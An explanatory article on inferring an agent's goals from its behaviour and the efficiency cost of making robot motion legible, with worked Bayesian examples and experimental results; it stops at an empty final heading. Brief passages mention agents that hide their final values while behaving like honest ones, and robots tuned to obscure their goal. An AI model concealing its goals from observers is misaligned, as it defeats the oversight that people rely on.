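# The cost of making an AI agent's intentions readable from its behaviour

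## What does it mean to read an agent's intentions from what it does?

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. People do it with each other all day, mostly without noticing, and engineers have written programs that do it for uses such as surveillance and video games. It is difficult because an observer sees only the behaviour, and the same behaviour can often serve several goals. An agent can help by acting in a way that fits only one of them. This tends to take extra effort, because the easiest way to reach a goal is often not the one that shows it most clearly.

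In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) describe a robot and a person clearing a table side by side. The robot reaches towards a green object and a red one that are close together, and the person has to guess which it will take. If the robot's hand heads straight for the green object, the first part of its path would suit the red one almost as well, so the person has to wait to tell which it is. If the hand bends away from the red object, the person can tell much earlier, but the hand travels further than it needs to. Dragan and Srinivasa call the bent path more legible and the straight one more predictable.

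A goal is the outcome an agent acts to bring about. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* (Van-Horenbeke and Peer, 2021) gives the example of someone who goes to the bakery to get bread, and gets bread to have lunch. Getting bread is the goal of the trip, but it is an instrumental goal because the person wants the bread for lunch.

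A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that an observer sees, such as the positions of the robot's hand from start to grasp. A policy is the rule for what an agent does in each situation, including situations the observer never sees. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action for how much the agent values it. For example, a robot might get 10 points for each object it clears and lose 1 point for each second it takes. The efficiency loss of a behaviour is how much more it takes, in distance or time for example, than the most efficient behaviour that reaches the same goal. If the straight reach is 50 centimetres long and the bent one 60, the bent reach has an efficiency loss of 10 centimetres, or 20 per cent.

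### From behaviour to probabilities

Each possible goal predicts some behaviour. Bayes' rule runs those predictions backwards, from the behaviour to the goal:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The term on the far right is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing anything. The term next to it is the likelihood, the probability of the behaviour if the agent had that goal. With only two goals, it is easier to work in odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

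Suppose the person at the table starts with even odds on green and red, and then sees the hand drift a little to the green side. Suppose also that the hand drifts this way in 60 out of 100 reaches for the green object and 20 out of 100 reaches for the red one. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, so the odds on green go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability of green rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Another independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the odds to 9:1, or 90 per cent. The result also depends on the prior. Someone who began by thinking red three times as likely as green would only reach even odds after the first drift.

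Now suppose the hand moves straight ahead, as it would in 80 out of 100 reaches for either object. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. The person has watched a purposeful movement without learning which object it is for, and watching more closely would not help. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small example from a test in which language models guessed the goal of an agent that stacks lettered blocks. After seeing only that the agent put down block D, a model gave every candidate goal the same likelihood. Once the agent had put A on S and then C on A, the model picked the goal that contained that stack.

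What an observer learns about an agent's intention is measured in bits. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If a hand could equally well be reaching for any of eight objects on a table, a movement that rules out four gives the observer one bit, and identifying the right object takes three bits in total.

### Why observers expect efficiency

The likelihoods in the table example were made up. In practice, people seem to estimate them by expecting agents to be efficient. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, call this the principle of rational action, under which a goal explains an action if and only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach that goal, given the physical constraints. Someone who knows any two of the action, the goal and the constraints can often infer the third.

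Much of the evidence comes from studies of infants, in which psychologists gauge surprise by how long an infant looks at something. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed one-year-olds an animated circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach another circle. Then they removed the obstacle. The infants looked longer when the circle made the same jump, which was now unnecessary, than when it went straight across, even though the straight path was the new one. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes a control version in which the obstacle stood behind the moving circle from the start, so the jump had never served a purpose. Infants who saw this version did not show the same pattern.

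A simpler explanation might be that infants only know that things tend to move in straight lines, or that they learn during the experiment that this particular figure jumps just high enough. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tried to rule out both. They showed 20 six-month-olds a red ball with a face that jumped over barriers of several heights to reach a blue cone, until the infants' attention had fallen by half. Then a much lower barrier appeared. The ball cleared it with either a low jump, which the infants had not seen before, or a needlessly high one, which they had. Both paths were curved, so an expectation of straight-line motion could not explain a difference in looking time. The infants looked at the high jump for 16.24 seconds on average and at the low jump for 11.35.

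A control group of 20 infants saw the same movements with the barrier beyond the cone, where it blocked nothing. Their looking times showed no reliable difference (11.21 seconds for the high jump, 12.76 for the low one), so high jumps are not simply more fun to watch. Another 20 infants first watched the ball make pointless jumps and only then saw a barrier in its way. They too looked longer at the high jump (12.54 seconds against 10.20). They expected efficiency from an agent that had never shown any, which suggests that observers start with this assumption rather than learning it from each agent.

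The samples are small. The difference between the main group and the control group had a p-value of 0.042, which rose to 0.081 when Liu and Spelke left out one unusually influential infant. But *Better Together* also supports the general finding. Its 14-month-olds looked for 10.3 seconds at an agent that took the harder way to a goal and for 8.1 seconds at one that took the easy way.

Csibra and Gergely argue that an infant can make sense of the circle's jump using only the obstacle and the end point, without attributing desires or beliefs to the circle. This is useful for anyone who wants to ask about a machine's goals without first settling whether it has a mind.

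Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into a calculation. Inverse planning means inferring from an agent's actions which goal would have led a roughly rational planner to take them. Their model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal through that action, and β is how reliably the agent picks the better option.

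For example, suppose one step leads to goal B at a total cost of 5 and another at a total cost of 7. With β = 1, an agent that wants B is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to take the first step as the second. With β = 2 it is about 55 times as likely, and with β = 0.5 only about 2.7 times. A wasteful step is therefore evidence against B, and the evidence is stronger the more competent the observer believes the agent to be. An observer can use a step to distinguish between two goals when it would be wasteful for one and sensible for the other.

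To see whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues had 16 adults watch 99 short animations of an "alien" crossing a maze towards one of three marked places, A, B or C. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. They rated A and B about the same while the path so far was essentially the shortest route to both, then clearly favoured one once the alien was a step or so past the wall in the middle. When the wall had a gap and the alien walked round it anyway, participants rated B unlikely earlier than they did for the same path round a solid wall, because an alien bound for B would have taken the shortcut through the gap.

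The best version of the model, which lets the goal change along the way, correlated 0.97 with people's ratings, but a crude rule that looks only at the alien's latest step correlated 0.96. Better evidence for inverse planning comes from the clips where the latest steps were ambiguous but the whole path was not. In those clips, people rated the goal favoured by the earlier path nearly twice as likely as its rival, much as the planning models did, while the crude rule scored the two nearly equally.

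### Target, plan and final values

People who rely on an AI agent have watched it in some situations and want to know what it will do in others. A record of its past behaviour isn't enough to tell them, but a correct account of its goal would help a lot, because a goal has implications for situations that nobody has watched. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, 2026) calls this kind of understanding fundamental to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

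Inferring an agent's goal from its actions depends on having the right idea of how it plans, and real agents are not perfectly efficient. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans only a limited distance ahead before it acts. The program can recognise that an agent is trying to get a blue gem even when the agent fails because it used its first key to get closer to the gem and overlooked two other keys it needed. Elhadad's method learns from demonstrations how agents pursue each goal, including the mistakes they make. On agents with a systematic bias, it improved the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5.

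Early guesses about an agent's goal are poor. In the tests of *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the best machine observer identified the right goal 14 per cent of the time after seeing a tenth of the agent's path, 36 per cent after half and 59 per cent after nine tenths.

How hard it is to read an agent's intentions depends a great deal on whether the observer wants to know its immediate target, its plan or its final values. The immediate target is the object or place at the end of the current movement, such as the green object or the bakery. The plan is the course of action the movement belongs to, such as clearing the table or getting bread for lunch. Final values are the things the agent wants for their own sake and would still pursue if the plan failed.

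An agent's target is the easiest thing to read from its behaviour because the candidates are few and usually in plain view, and the movement ends at the target within seconds. Baker and colleagues' participants knew from the start that the alien was going to A, B or C, so their success shows only that they could read its target.

A plan is harder to read because most of it has not happened yet and because the same step can belong to many plans. To tell whether an action is only a means, Csibra suggests asking whether the agent would still do it if it were not needed. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns this question into a test for machine observers. An agent repeatedly fetches a key, unlocks a barrier and goes to an object behind it. Then the barrier disappears. An agent that wanted the object should now ignore the key, whereas one that still goes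 for the key was probably after something else. Without this change, the observer could not have told the two explanations apart, however many times the agent repeated the task.

An observer trying to infer an agent's final values often has no list of candidates to choose from and no point at which the answer is revealed. In a common illustration, Stevenson's Dr Jekyll picks up a scalpel to heal a patient and, as Mr Hyde, makes the same movement to kill one. Jacob (2008), in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, distinguishes the immediate "motor intention" in a movement from the intention behind it, and doubts that mentally rehearsing someone's movements could reveal the second. Plans are ambiguous in the same way, because gaining resources or keeping options open is useful for almost any final goal.

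AI agents add their own difficulties. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites proofs that observers can learn only a strictly limited amount about an agent's goals from its behaviour when the agent's picture of the world is wrong or when conditions shift. Shifted conditions are also when people most want to know those goals.

An agent may also know that someone is watching. Van-Horenbeke and Peer distinguish agents that disregard the observer from those that try to help or deceive the observer. The difference hardly matters for a hand reaching across a table, because the grasp reveals the target a second later. An agent that hides its final values can go undetected for much longer, especially if it would act just as an honest agent would in every situation people observe.

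## Why can the most efficient path hide where an agent is going?

When a green object sits near a red one, a robot's direct reach for the green object hides its goal because most of that motion would also be a sensible way to reach for the red one. Roboticists often assumed that a robot that moves as people expect also makes its intentions clear. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that expected motion and clear motion are different and often conflict.

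### Two inferences in opposite directions

Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion. For example, someone who knows that a friend wants coffee expects the friend to pour beans into the grinder, while someone who sees the friend pouring beans guesses that the friend is making coffee.

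Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting, where the word "legible" comes from. People write carefully when they want others to read their writing, but in a diary they fall back on old habits and write with as little effort as possible. A friend who opened the diary would expect the usual scrawl and be surprised by neat letters, even though they would be easier to read.

Predictability and legibility are easy to confuse because they often go together. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, give the example of a robot in a corridor. The efficient path to one end would not help it reach the other, so a robot that takes that path is both predictable and legible. The most predictable path has the highest P(path | goal), and the most legible path has the highest P(goal | path). They are the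 same path when efficient motion towards the true goal would be very unlikely for an agent with any other goal.

When two goals are close together, the most predictable path to one of them may not be the most legible. Suppose a hand goes straight ahead in 80 out of 100 reaches for either of two objects, and swings out to the right in 6 out of 100 reaches for the right-hand object and 1 out of 100 for the left-hand one. An observer who knows the hand is going for the right-hand object should expect the straight path. An observer who thinks the two objects equally likely would learn nothing from the straight path, but would be 86 per cent sure of the right-hand object after seeing the swing. To find the predictable path, a robot only has to compare paths to one goal. Dragan points out in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that to find the legible path, a robot also has to consider which other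 goals the observer might infer from each path.

Legibility also depends on what the observer needs to know. A person walking towards a robot in a corridor can usually see which end it is heading for, but still needs to know which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk past a robot in a corridor. Participants moved more smoothly when the robot's path signalled the side it would pass on than when it signalled the robot's destination.

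### From cost to probability

Dragan and Srinivasa's measure of legibility starts with a cost, C, which is whatever the observer expects the robot to keep low. C could be the length of the path. In their examples, it is the robot's squared speed added up over time, which is lowest for a straight line at a steady speed. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest C.

An observer would not be astonished by a path slightly longer than the best one, so other paths need some probability too. Dragan supposes that the observer has an idea of how costly the path will be on average, and no other expectations. The probability distribution that fits this and assumes as little as possible beyond it (the "maximum entropy" distribution) makes probability fall exponentially with cost, as in Baker and colleagues' model of the alien in the maze:

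P(path) ∝ exp(−C(path))

Dragan folds that model's multiplier, β, into C, so the units matter. Measuring a path in centimetres instead of metres would make every difference in cost 100 times larger, and the imagined observer would be far less tolerant of inefficient paths.

The observer usually has to judge from part of a path. Call the starting point S and the point the agent has reached Q. If the agent's goal is G, how probable is the path from S to Q? The answer is the share of the probability of all paths from S to G that belongs to paths beginning this way. Calculating it exactly means adding up every possible way of finishing the movement, which is impractical for an arm with many joints. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore use only the cheapest way of finishing, and write its cost as V_G(Q). This shortcut suits the squared-speed cost and is rougher for path length. Bayes' rule then gives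 the probability of each goal:

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path from S to Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

The top of the fraction contains the total cost of reaching G by way of the path so far, if the agent moves efficiently from now on. The bottom contains the cost of the lowest-cost path to G from the start. The difference between the two costs is the extra cost the agent has already incurred if G is its goal. The observer therefore judges the goal with the smallest extra cost to be the most likely, unless the prior favours another goal.

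The cost of the path so far is the same whichever goal the agent has, so it cancels out when the observer compares goals, and only the agent's current position matters. This imagined observer would assign each goal the same probability whether a hand wandered around the table before reaching Q or went straight there. Real people, however, may stop believing in either goal if the path becomes strange enough.

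The legibility score is an average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

Legibility(path) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The function f(t) gives more weight to early moments, because an observer who learns the goal just before the movement ends can do little with the knowledge. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily to zero at the end. A path that made the goal certain from the first instant would score 1, while a path that revealed nothing about which of two equally likely goals was the true one would score 0.5.

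### A map with two goals

Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) and could be going to either of two goals, L at (−1, 10) or R at (1, 10). If one unit is 10 centimetres, the goals are 20 centimetres apart and about a metre from the start. The agent is going to R, and shorter paths are more efficient. The observer initially thinks both goals are equally likely.

The straight path to R is 10.05 units long. Halfway along it, at (0.5, 5), the agent is 5.02 units from R and 5.22 units from L. It has travelled no extra distance if its goal is R, and about 0.2 units extra, or 2 per cent of the journey, if its goal is L. The exponentials turn these extra distances into weights of 1 for R and about 0.82 for L, so the probability of R is 1/1.82, or about 0.55.

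Halfway through a perfectly efficient movement, an observer knows little more about the goal than before it began. A bet on R at this point would be wrong about 45 times in 100. Being sure of the goal takes one bit of information, and the observer's uncertainty has fallen by less than a hundredth of a bit. The table covers the same path to its end.

| Share of the path covered | Position | Distance left to R | Distance from L | Probability of R |
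|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 10.05 | 10.05 | 0.50 |
| A quarter | (0.25, 2.5) | 7.54 | 7.60 | 0.52 |
| Half | (0.5, 5) | 5.02 | 5.22 | 0.55 |
| Three quarters | (0.75, 7.5) | 2.51 | 3.05 | 0.63 |
| Nine tenths | (0.9, 9) | 1.00 | 2.15 | 0.76 |
| All | (1, 10) | 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 |

A watcher who wants to be 75 per cent sure before acting has to wait until the agent has covered almost nine tenths of the path. If the agent moves at a steady speed, the path's legibility score is 0.54, only slightly above the 0.5 that a path revealing nothing would score. The probability that the agent's goal is R is still only 0.88 when it arrives there, because the formula includes the possibility that the agent will pass through R on its way to L. A real watcher could rule that out by seeing the agent stop.

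The map is ambiguous because the goals are close together compared with their distance from the start. If they were six units apart instead of two, at (−3, 10) and (3, 10), the straight path would give R a probability of 0.82 at the halfway point. Shrinking the original map to a tenth of its size would make the path more ambiguous, with a halfway probability of 0.505, because a trip to the wrong side would add almost no distance. Dragan and Srinivasa find both effects in their own examples, where the robot needs to exaggerate its motion more when the goals are closer together or closer to the start.

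The figure of 0.55 also depends on how much efficiency the watcher expects. Goyal and colleagues divide the cost by λ, which is larger for people paying less attention, such as a pedestrian texting. With λ = 1, the formula is the one above. With λ = 0.1, the watcher would be 88 per cent sure of R at the halfway point, because a loss of 0.2 units would be strong evidence against L. As λ grows, the probability falls towards 0.5 and the watcher learns less and less from any path.

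### Testing the conflict on people

To find out whether people see motion this way, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a character reaching for one of two objects that were close together. The character was a dot on a screen (the "point robot"), a two-armed robot named HERB, or a human. Each had a direct path, which scored higher for predictability in the model, and a path that bent out to the right, which scored higher for legibility. For HERB, the predictability scores were 0.54 for the direct path and 0.42 for the bent one, but the legibility scores were much closer, at 0.63 and 0.67 respectively.

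The researchers tried to make sure people were responding to the path itself. HERB's elbow, fingers and timing were the same in both its videos, and the human's head was out of frame so that gaze couldn't reveal the goal.

One group of participants judged predictability. They knew the goal, drew the path they expected the character to take, and rated how well each video matched their expectation on a scale from 1 to 7. The direct paths scored 0.8 points higher on average than the bent ones. A separate group judged legibility. Each person watched one video and stopped it as soon as they knew which object the character was reaching for. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The bent paths averaged 6.75 and the direct paths 5.73. Someone who stopped the video at a random time and guessed would average 2.5.

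Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001 for predictability and p = 0.019 for legibility), but the choice of path accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in each measure. The bent path should therefore bring a modest benefit on average, at least in a scene like this one.

The legibility score treats people who guessed wrong as if they would have stayed wrong until the end, which is a little unfair to them. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore also estimated the chance of a correct answer at each moment, assuming that it began at 50 per cent and reached 100 per cent when the hand arrived. This chance was higher for the bent path throughout. The advantage was clear for the dot and for HERB but weaker for the human. People watching the human were usually right but took longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations of human movement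 that even a slightly odd reach makes them hesitate.

The predictability result was less consistent. It was strong for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa say it also held for the human, but they print a p-value of 0.28 for this comparison, which would not normally count as significant and may be a misprint. It failed for HERB, where people found the bent path at least as close to their expectations as the direct one. Their drawings help explain this, since most people drew a straight line for the dot and the human, but for HERB they were split between straight lines and curves that looked like the bent path.

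### Each observer's idea of efficiency

Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people with no technical background how they expected HERB to reach for the object. All five described different paths and gave different reasons. One thought HERB's hand was so big that a direct reach would knock over the other object, so it would have to come in from the right. Another also expected it to come from the right, but because they thought a robot would be more careful than a person. A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, along two straight segments. The fourth thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth thought it would push against the other object for support.

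These people all expected HERB to move sensibly, but they disagreed about what was sensible for a robot with its body. The direct path was best under the cost function the researchers had chosen, but many participants had a different one in mind. This matters for legibility as well as predictability, because the formula for the probability of each goal uses the observer's idea of the cost function, C. The engineers' choice of C therefore only helps if the observer shares it.

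On the map, suppose the watcher expects the agent to move sideways or forwards but never diagonally, much as the third person expected HERB to move one joint at a time. The length of a trip is then the sideways distance plus the forward distance. At (0.5, 5), the agent has 5.5 units left to R and would have 6.5 left to L. The difference is now a whole unit, so this watcher puts the probability of R at 0.73. The first watcher was still close to even odds with the agent in the same position.

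The bent path still helped people recognise HERB's goal, even though they disagreed about how HERB would move. This is probably because swinging out to the right is a wasteful way to reach the left-hand object by most measures of efficiency. A robot may therefore be able to make its goal clear without knowing exactly what its observer expects, as long as its path would look wasteful for the other goals under any expectation the observer is likely to have.

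Experience can bring people's expectations closer to how the robot moves. In another follow-up, Dragan showed 16 people a video of HERB making a direct reach in a different situation before asking them to compare the two paths. This time 70 per cent said the direct path matched their expectations better, while 30 per cent still chose the bent path. Dragan reports the result as significant, but if 70 per cent means 11 of the 16 people, random choices would produce a majority at least that large about one time in ten. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a larger online study in which 50 people predicted robot motion better after watching examples. They still couldn't identify the robot's motions reliably, especially when the movements were complex.

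More recent research suggests that path length is too simple a measure of cost for a robot with arms. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, showed 60 people an agent rearranging toy blocks. In some trials, participants saw the agent's first action and judged which of two finished arrangements it was aiming for. In others, they knew the arrangement and judged which of two actions had come first. The researchers compared these answers with a model in which a plan's probability falls exponentially with its cost, as in Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, but with cost measured as the kinetic energy of the agent's movements. The model's predictions correlated 0.88 with people's judgments.

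The model also simulates gravity. In one plan, the agent picks up a single block and lets the blocks resting on it fall into place instead of moving them one by one. A version without the physics matched people's judgements less well, and so did a version that used plan length as the cost. The agents in the experiment had human bodies, so we can't tell from the results which cost people apply to HERB. But if people consider an agent's body and the objects around it, it makes sense that their expectations of an unfamiliar robot differed so much.

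To be legible, a robot therefore needs a model of how the observer thinks the robot works. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe this as two layers of belief, in which the robot tries to make the observer think that the robot's goal is G. They calculate legibility inside the observer's model of the robot, which may be inaccurate. If that model differs too much from the one the robot plans with, the observer can find the robot's behaviour illegible however carefully the robot planned it, and the robot may have to explain itself.

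Robotics researchers still use the two definitions and the time-weighted score, for example in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025). Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues also use them in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), but call the assumption that the observer and the robot share a cost function "convenient but restrictive". They propose to estimate people's expectations directly, by asking people to demonstrate the motion they would choose in a given situation and by recording when they step in to stop or correct the robot. A motion that people would often demonstrate and seldom interrupt would count as predictable, even if nobody could write down the cost function it minimises.

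## How much efficiency must a robot give up to make its goal clear?

On the map with goals L at (−1, 10) and R at (1, 10), an agent that heads straight from (0, 0) to R leaves the watcher only 55 per cent sure of R at the halfway point. The agent can raise that figure by bending its path away from L, for example by going straight to (2, 5) and then straight to R. At the bend it is 5.10 units from R and 5.83 from L, and this difference of 0.73 makes the watcher 68 per cent sure of R. The path is 10.48 units long instead of 10.05, an efficiency loss of about 4 per cent.

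| Point the agent passes through | Length of path | Efficiency loss | Probability of R at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 5), on the straight path | 10.05 | 0 | 0.55 |
| (1, 5) | 10.10 | 0.5% | 0.60 |
| (2, 5) | 10.48 | 4% | 0.68 |
| (3, 5) | 11.22 | 12% | 0.73 |
| (4, 5) | 12.23 | 22% | 0.78 |
| (6, 5) | 14.88 | 48% | 0.82 |
| (10, 5) | 21.48 | 114% | 0.86 |

The first small bend adds half a per cent to the journey and 5 points to the watcher's confidence. Going from (3, 5) to (4, 5) adds another 10 per cent to the journey for about 4 points. A slight bend adds very little length because a straight line is the shortest path. Doubling a small sideways shift roughly doubles the evidence for R but roughly quadruples the extra length. On wide detours, the extra length keeps growing while the evidence levels off.

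No detour, however long, can raise the odds on R above e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.88. This is because L is 2 units from R and the agent could always reach L by going to R first, so it can never be more than 2 units further from L than from R. At those odds, the watcher has still gained less than half of the one bit needed to be sure of the goal.

The ceiling depends on how much inefficiency the watcher tolerates. For a more distracted watcher (λ = 2 in Goyal and colleagues' version of the formula), it drops to 0.73. For one who expects ten times as much efficiency (λ = 0.1), the tiny detour through (1, 5) is enough to make R 98 per cent likely. An agent that people know to be efficient can therefore make its goal clear with a very small detour, because they will treat the detour as evidence of its goal.

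Two 2026 papers on how people correct robots, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also calculate legibility using path length as the cost, so their scores have the same kind of ceiling.

### What sets the price

How close the goals are to each other matters most. On the original map, the agent must lengthen its path by 48 per cent to be as clear at the halfway point as it would be on a straight path with the goals six units apart. If the goals were only one unit apart, no detour could raise the probability above 0.73.

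The agent also has to travel further to inform the watcher early. If it detours through (2, 5), which adds 4 per cent to the journey, the watcher gives R a probability of 0.68 when the agent is halfway to the goals. To give the watcher the same confidence a quarter of the way there, the agent has to go through (3, 2.5), which adds 16 per cent. Dragan and Srinivasa find that the planner moves the exaggerated part of the path earlier or later depending on which moments the legibility score weights most heavily.

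When there are obstacles, a robot may have to give up some of its safety margin to make its goal clear. In one of their examples, the cost function penalises both fast movement and paths that come close to an obstacle. The legible path still passes much nearer the obstacle than an observer would expect, because moving on that side best distinguishes the robot's goal from the other one.

Extra goals make every path less clear, and sometimes no detour helps. Suppose there is a third goal, M, at (0, 10), between L and R, and the watcher starts out thinking all three equally likely. The detour through (2, 5) now gives R a probability of only 0.46 at the bend, because an agent going to M would move in much the same way. An agent heading straight to M is even harder to read, since the probability of M at the halfway point is 0.34, barely above the one in three that the watcher started with. Bending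 to either side lowers that probability, because the bend fits the outer goal on that side better. Dragan and Srinivasa also found that the most legible path to a middle goal is the direct one.

The trade-off also appears in tasks other than movement through space. Persiani and Hellström tested legible plans on a range of standard planning problems, in which a plan is a list of actions such as moving or stacking things. More legible plans were generally less efficient, and they had to add a term to balance the two. Some problems left much more room to improve legibility than others, and in some tasks there may be no plan that both reaches the goal and clearly distinguishes it from the alternatives.

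### A cap on the detour

If the cost is squared speed, as in Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the ceiling on the probability of R disappears. With a fixed time left, the agent's lowest possible cost of finishing depends on the square of the remaining distance. On the map, the squared distance to L exceeds the squared distance to R by four times the agent's sideways position. This difference grows without limit as the agent moves right, so the probability of R can get arbitrarily close to 1.

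This causes trouble for a planner that starts with the direct path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score. Every further step to the right raises the score slightly, so the planner keeps going and the path can become absurdly long. The imagined observer only compares R with L, whereas a real person might start to think the robot was broken or doing something else.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, dealt with this by limiting how much the path may cost:

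maximise Legibility(path) subject to C(path) ≤ cap

They call the set of paths under the cap a "trust region", because it is where they trust their model of the observer. While the path costs less than the cap, the planner makes it more legible. Once the path reaches the cap, the planner can only reshape it in ways that don't raise the cost.

To find out where the cap should be, Dragan and Srinivasa made seven videos of the dot moving towards one of two goals. One showed the direct path, and the other six showed the most legible path under caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each participant watched one slow, 28-second video and stopped it when they recognised the goal. The researchers scored the responses as in the earlier experiment. They had 297 responses after discarding incomplete ones and those from people who failed an attention check.

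The size of the cap accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in scores. Every path with a cap of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the direct path, and average legibility was highest at a cap of 40. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected legibility to fall at the largest caps, but it did not fall significantly.

The stopping times may explain this result. With the largest cap, people tended either to recognise the goal almost at once or to wait until the end, so the scores gave little information about the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, the researchers showed 90 people the first half of a path and asked them to guess the goal and rate their confidence. Confidence, with wrong guesses counted against it, was higher for the cap of 40 than for either the direct path or the cap of 320. (The paper gives p = 0.45 for this comparison, but its t-value corresponds to about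 0.02, so 0.45 is probably a misprint.) People who saw the 320 path were also much more inclined to think that the dot was going to neither goal (p < 0.001).

This is good evidence that a detour can be too long to be worth making, at least for a dot on a screen. But we can't use it to work out what percentage of its efficiency a robot should give up, because the caps are in units of squared speed summed over time, and Dragan and Srinivasa don't give the direct path's value in those units. The best cap would probably also differ for another robot or scene. They suggest learning it from the user or setting it according to how ambiguous the direct path is, and they think a human-like character would need a lower cap.

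More recent methods let an engineer choose how legible a movement should be. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* trains a program on varied curved paths, each rated for legibility from −1 for the most ambiguous to 1 for the clearest. The direct, predictable path is near 0. The engineer picks a number, and the program generates a path at that level and then the robot actions to follow it. A robot that needs to move quickly could use a setting near 0, and one with a reason to hide its goal could use a negative setting. In simulated reaching tasks, the paths became steadily clearer as the number increased, and at the top setting they were about as legible as those of the best earlier method. The tests measured legibility with a formula and had no human participants.

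*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier method for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is and for needing someone to set its strength by hand. On the map, a robot that accounted for this ambiguity would take a wide detour when the goals are two units apart and hardly any detour when they are six apart.

### Exaggerated or straight?

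All of this assumes that bending away from the wrong goal helps real observers, and the evidence on that is mixed. For *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) began by filming 14 people reaching for one of two bottles 5 centimetres apart. Each person did this both while an experimenter ignored them and while one watched, in varying order. When watched, they had to make their choice as clear as possible through movement alone.

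The participants mostly made their goal clear by slowing down. The average reach took 750 milliseconds instead of 650, about 15 per cent longer, and they fully opened their hand earlier in the movement. Many also changed their grip, for example by taking the further bottle from the top. They rarely exaggerated the sideways movement noticeably, and did so only when one bottle partly blocked the other.

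The researchers then gave a simulated robot arm different combinations of these cues and asked 30 people to watch videos of it and guess its target as early as they could. The score was the share of the video a person watched before guessing correctly, with a wrong guess counting as the whole video, so lower was better. Exaggeration alone made the score worse, raising it from 0.53 with no cues to 0.63. A change of grip scored 0.52 alone and 0.49 with exaggeration. All four cues together did best, at 0.44.

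Both the setup and the scoring weaken these results. The participants saw everything from one camera position on a flat screen, where depth is hard to judge, and the robot only exaggerated sideways. The score is a share of the video rather than a number of seconds, so a slow reach can score well even if people wait longer to recognise the target.

Kebüde and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a type of straight motion conveyed intent better than a curved one. They describe a later comparison that found no single best method, and in which simple and straight motions could be as clear as exaggerated ones, depending on how human-like the robot was.

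The observer's viewpoint probably explains some of the disagreement. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) compared ten formulas for legibility with people's guesses. They showed 640 people parts of eight movements by a robot arm reaching for one of three objects. For most of the formulas, the correlation with how often people guessed correctly was only around 0.5 in magnitude. The formula they recommended uses the hand's direction of movement, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's uses only its position.

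In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated movements from one of three angles. The angle changed how often they guessed correctly, but most of the formulas don't include it. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula scored the straight path as more legible, but people found the other one clearer. Because the test used only two movements, it shows that the formula can get the order wrong but not how often it does. A robot that relies on the formula could therefore lose efficiency on a detour that its observer can't see properly, or fail to take one that would have helped.

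Exaggeration did help in a simulated restaurant. In *Legibot*, Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024) programmed a wheeled robot to avoid directions it would take towards other customers and to try to stay in view of the customer it was approaching. They showed 132 people videos from a customer's position and asked whom the robot was approaching. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gave more weight to early answers, the legible planner scored between 0.75 and 0.85 and the ordinary one between 0.5 and 0.6. The advantage came from the first half of the journey. By the third quarter, people did about equally well with either planner. Amirian and colleagues warn that such a robot may zigzag to avoid seeming to head for someone else, and they leave open how to balance clarity against efficiency.

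### What the robot loses and people gain

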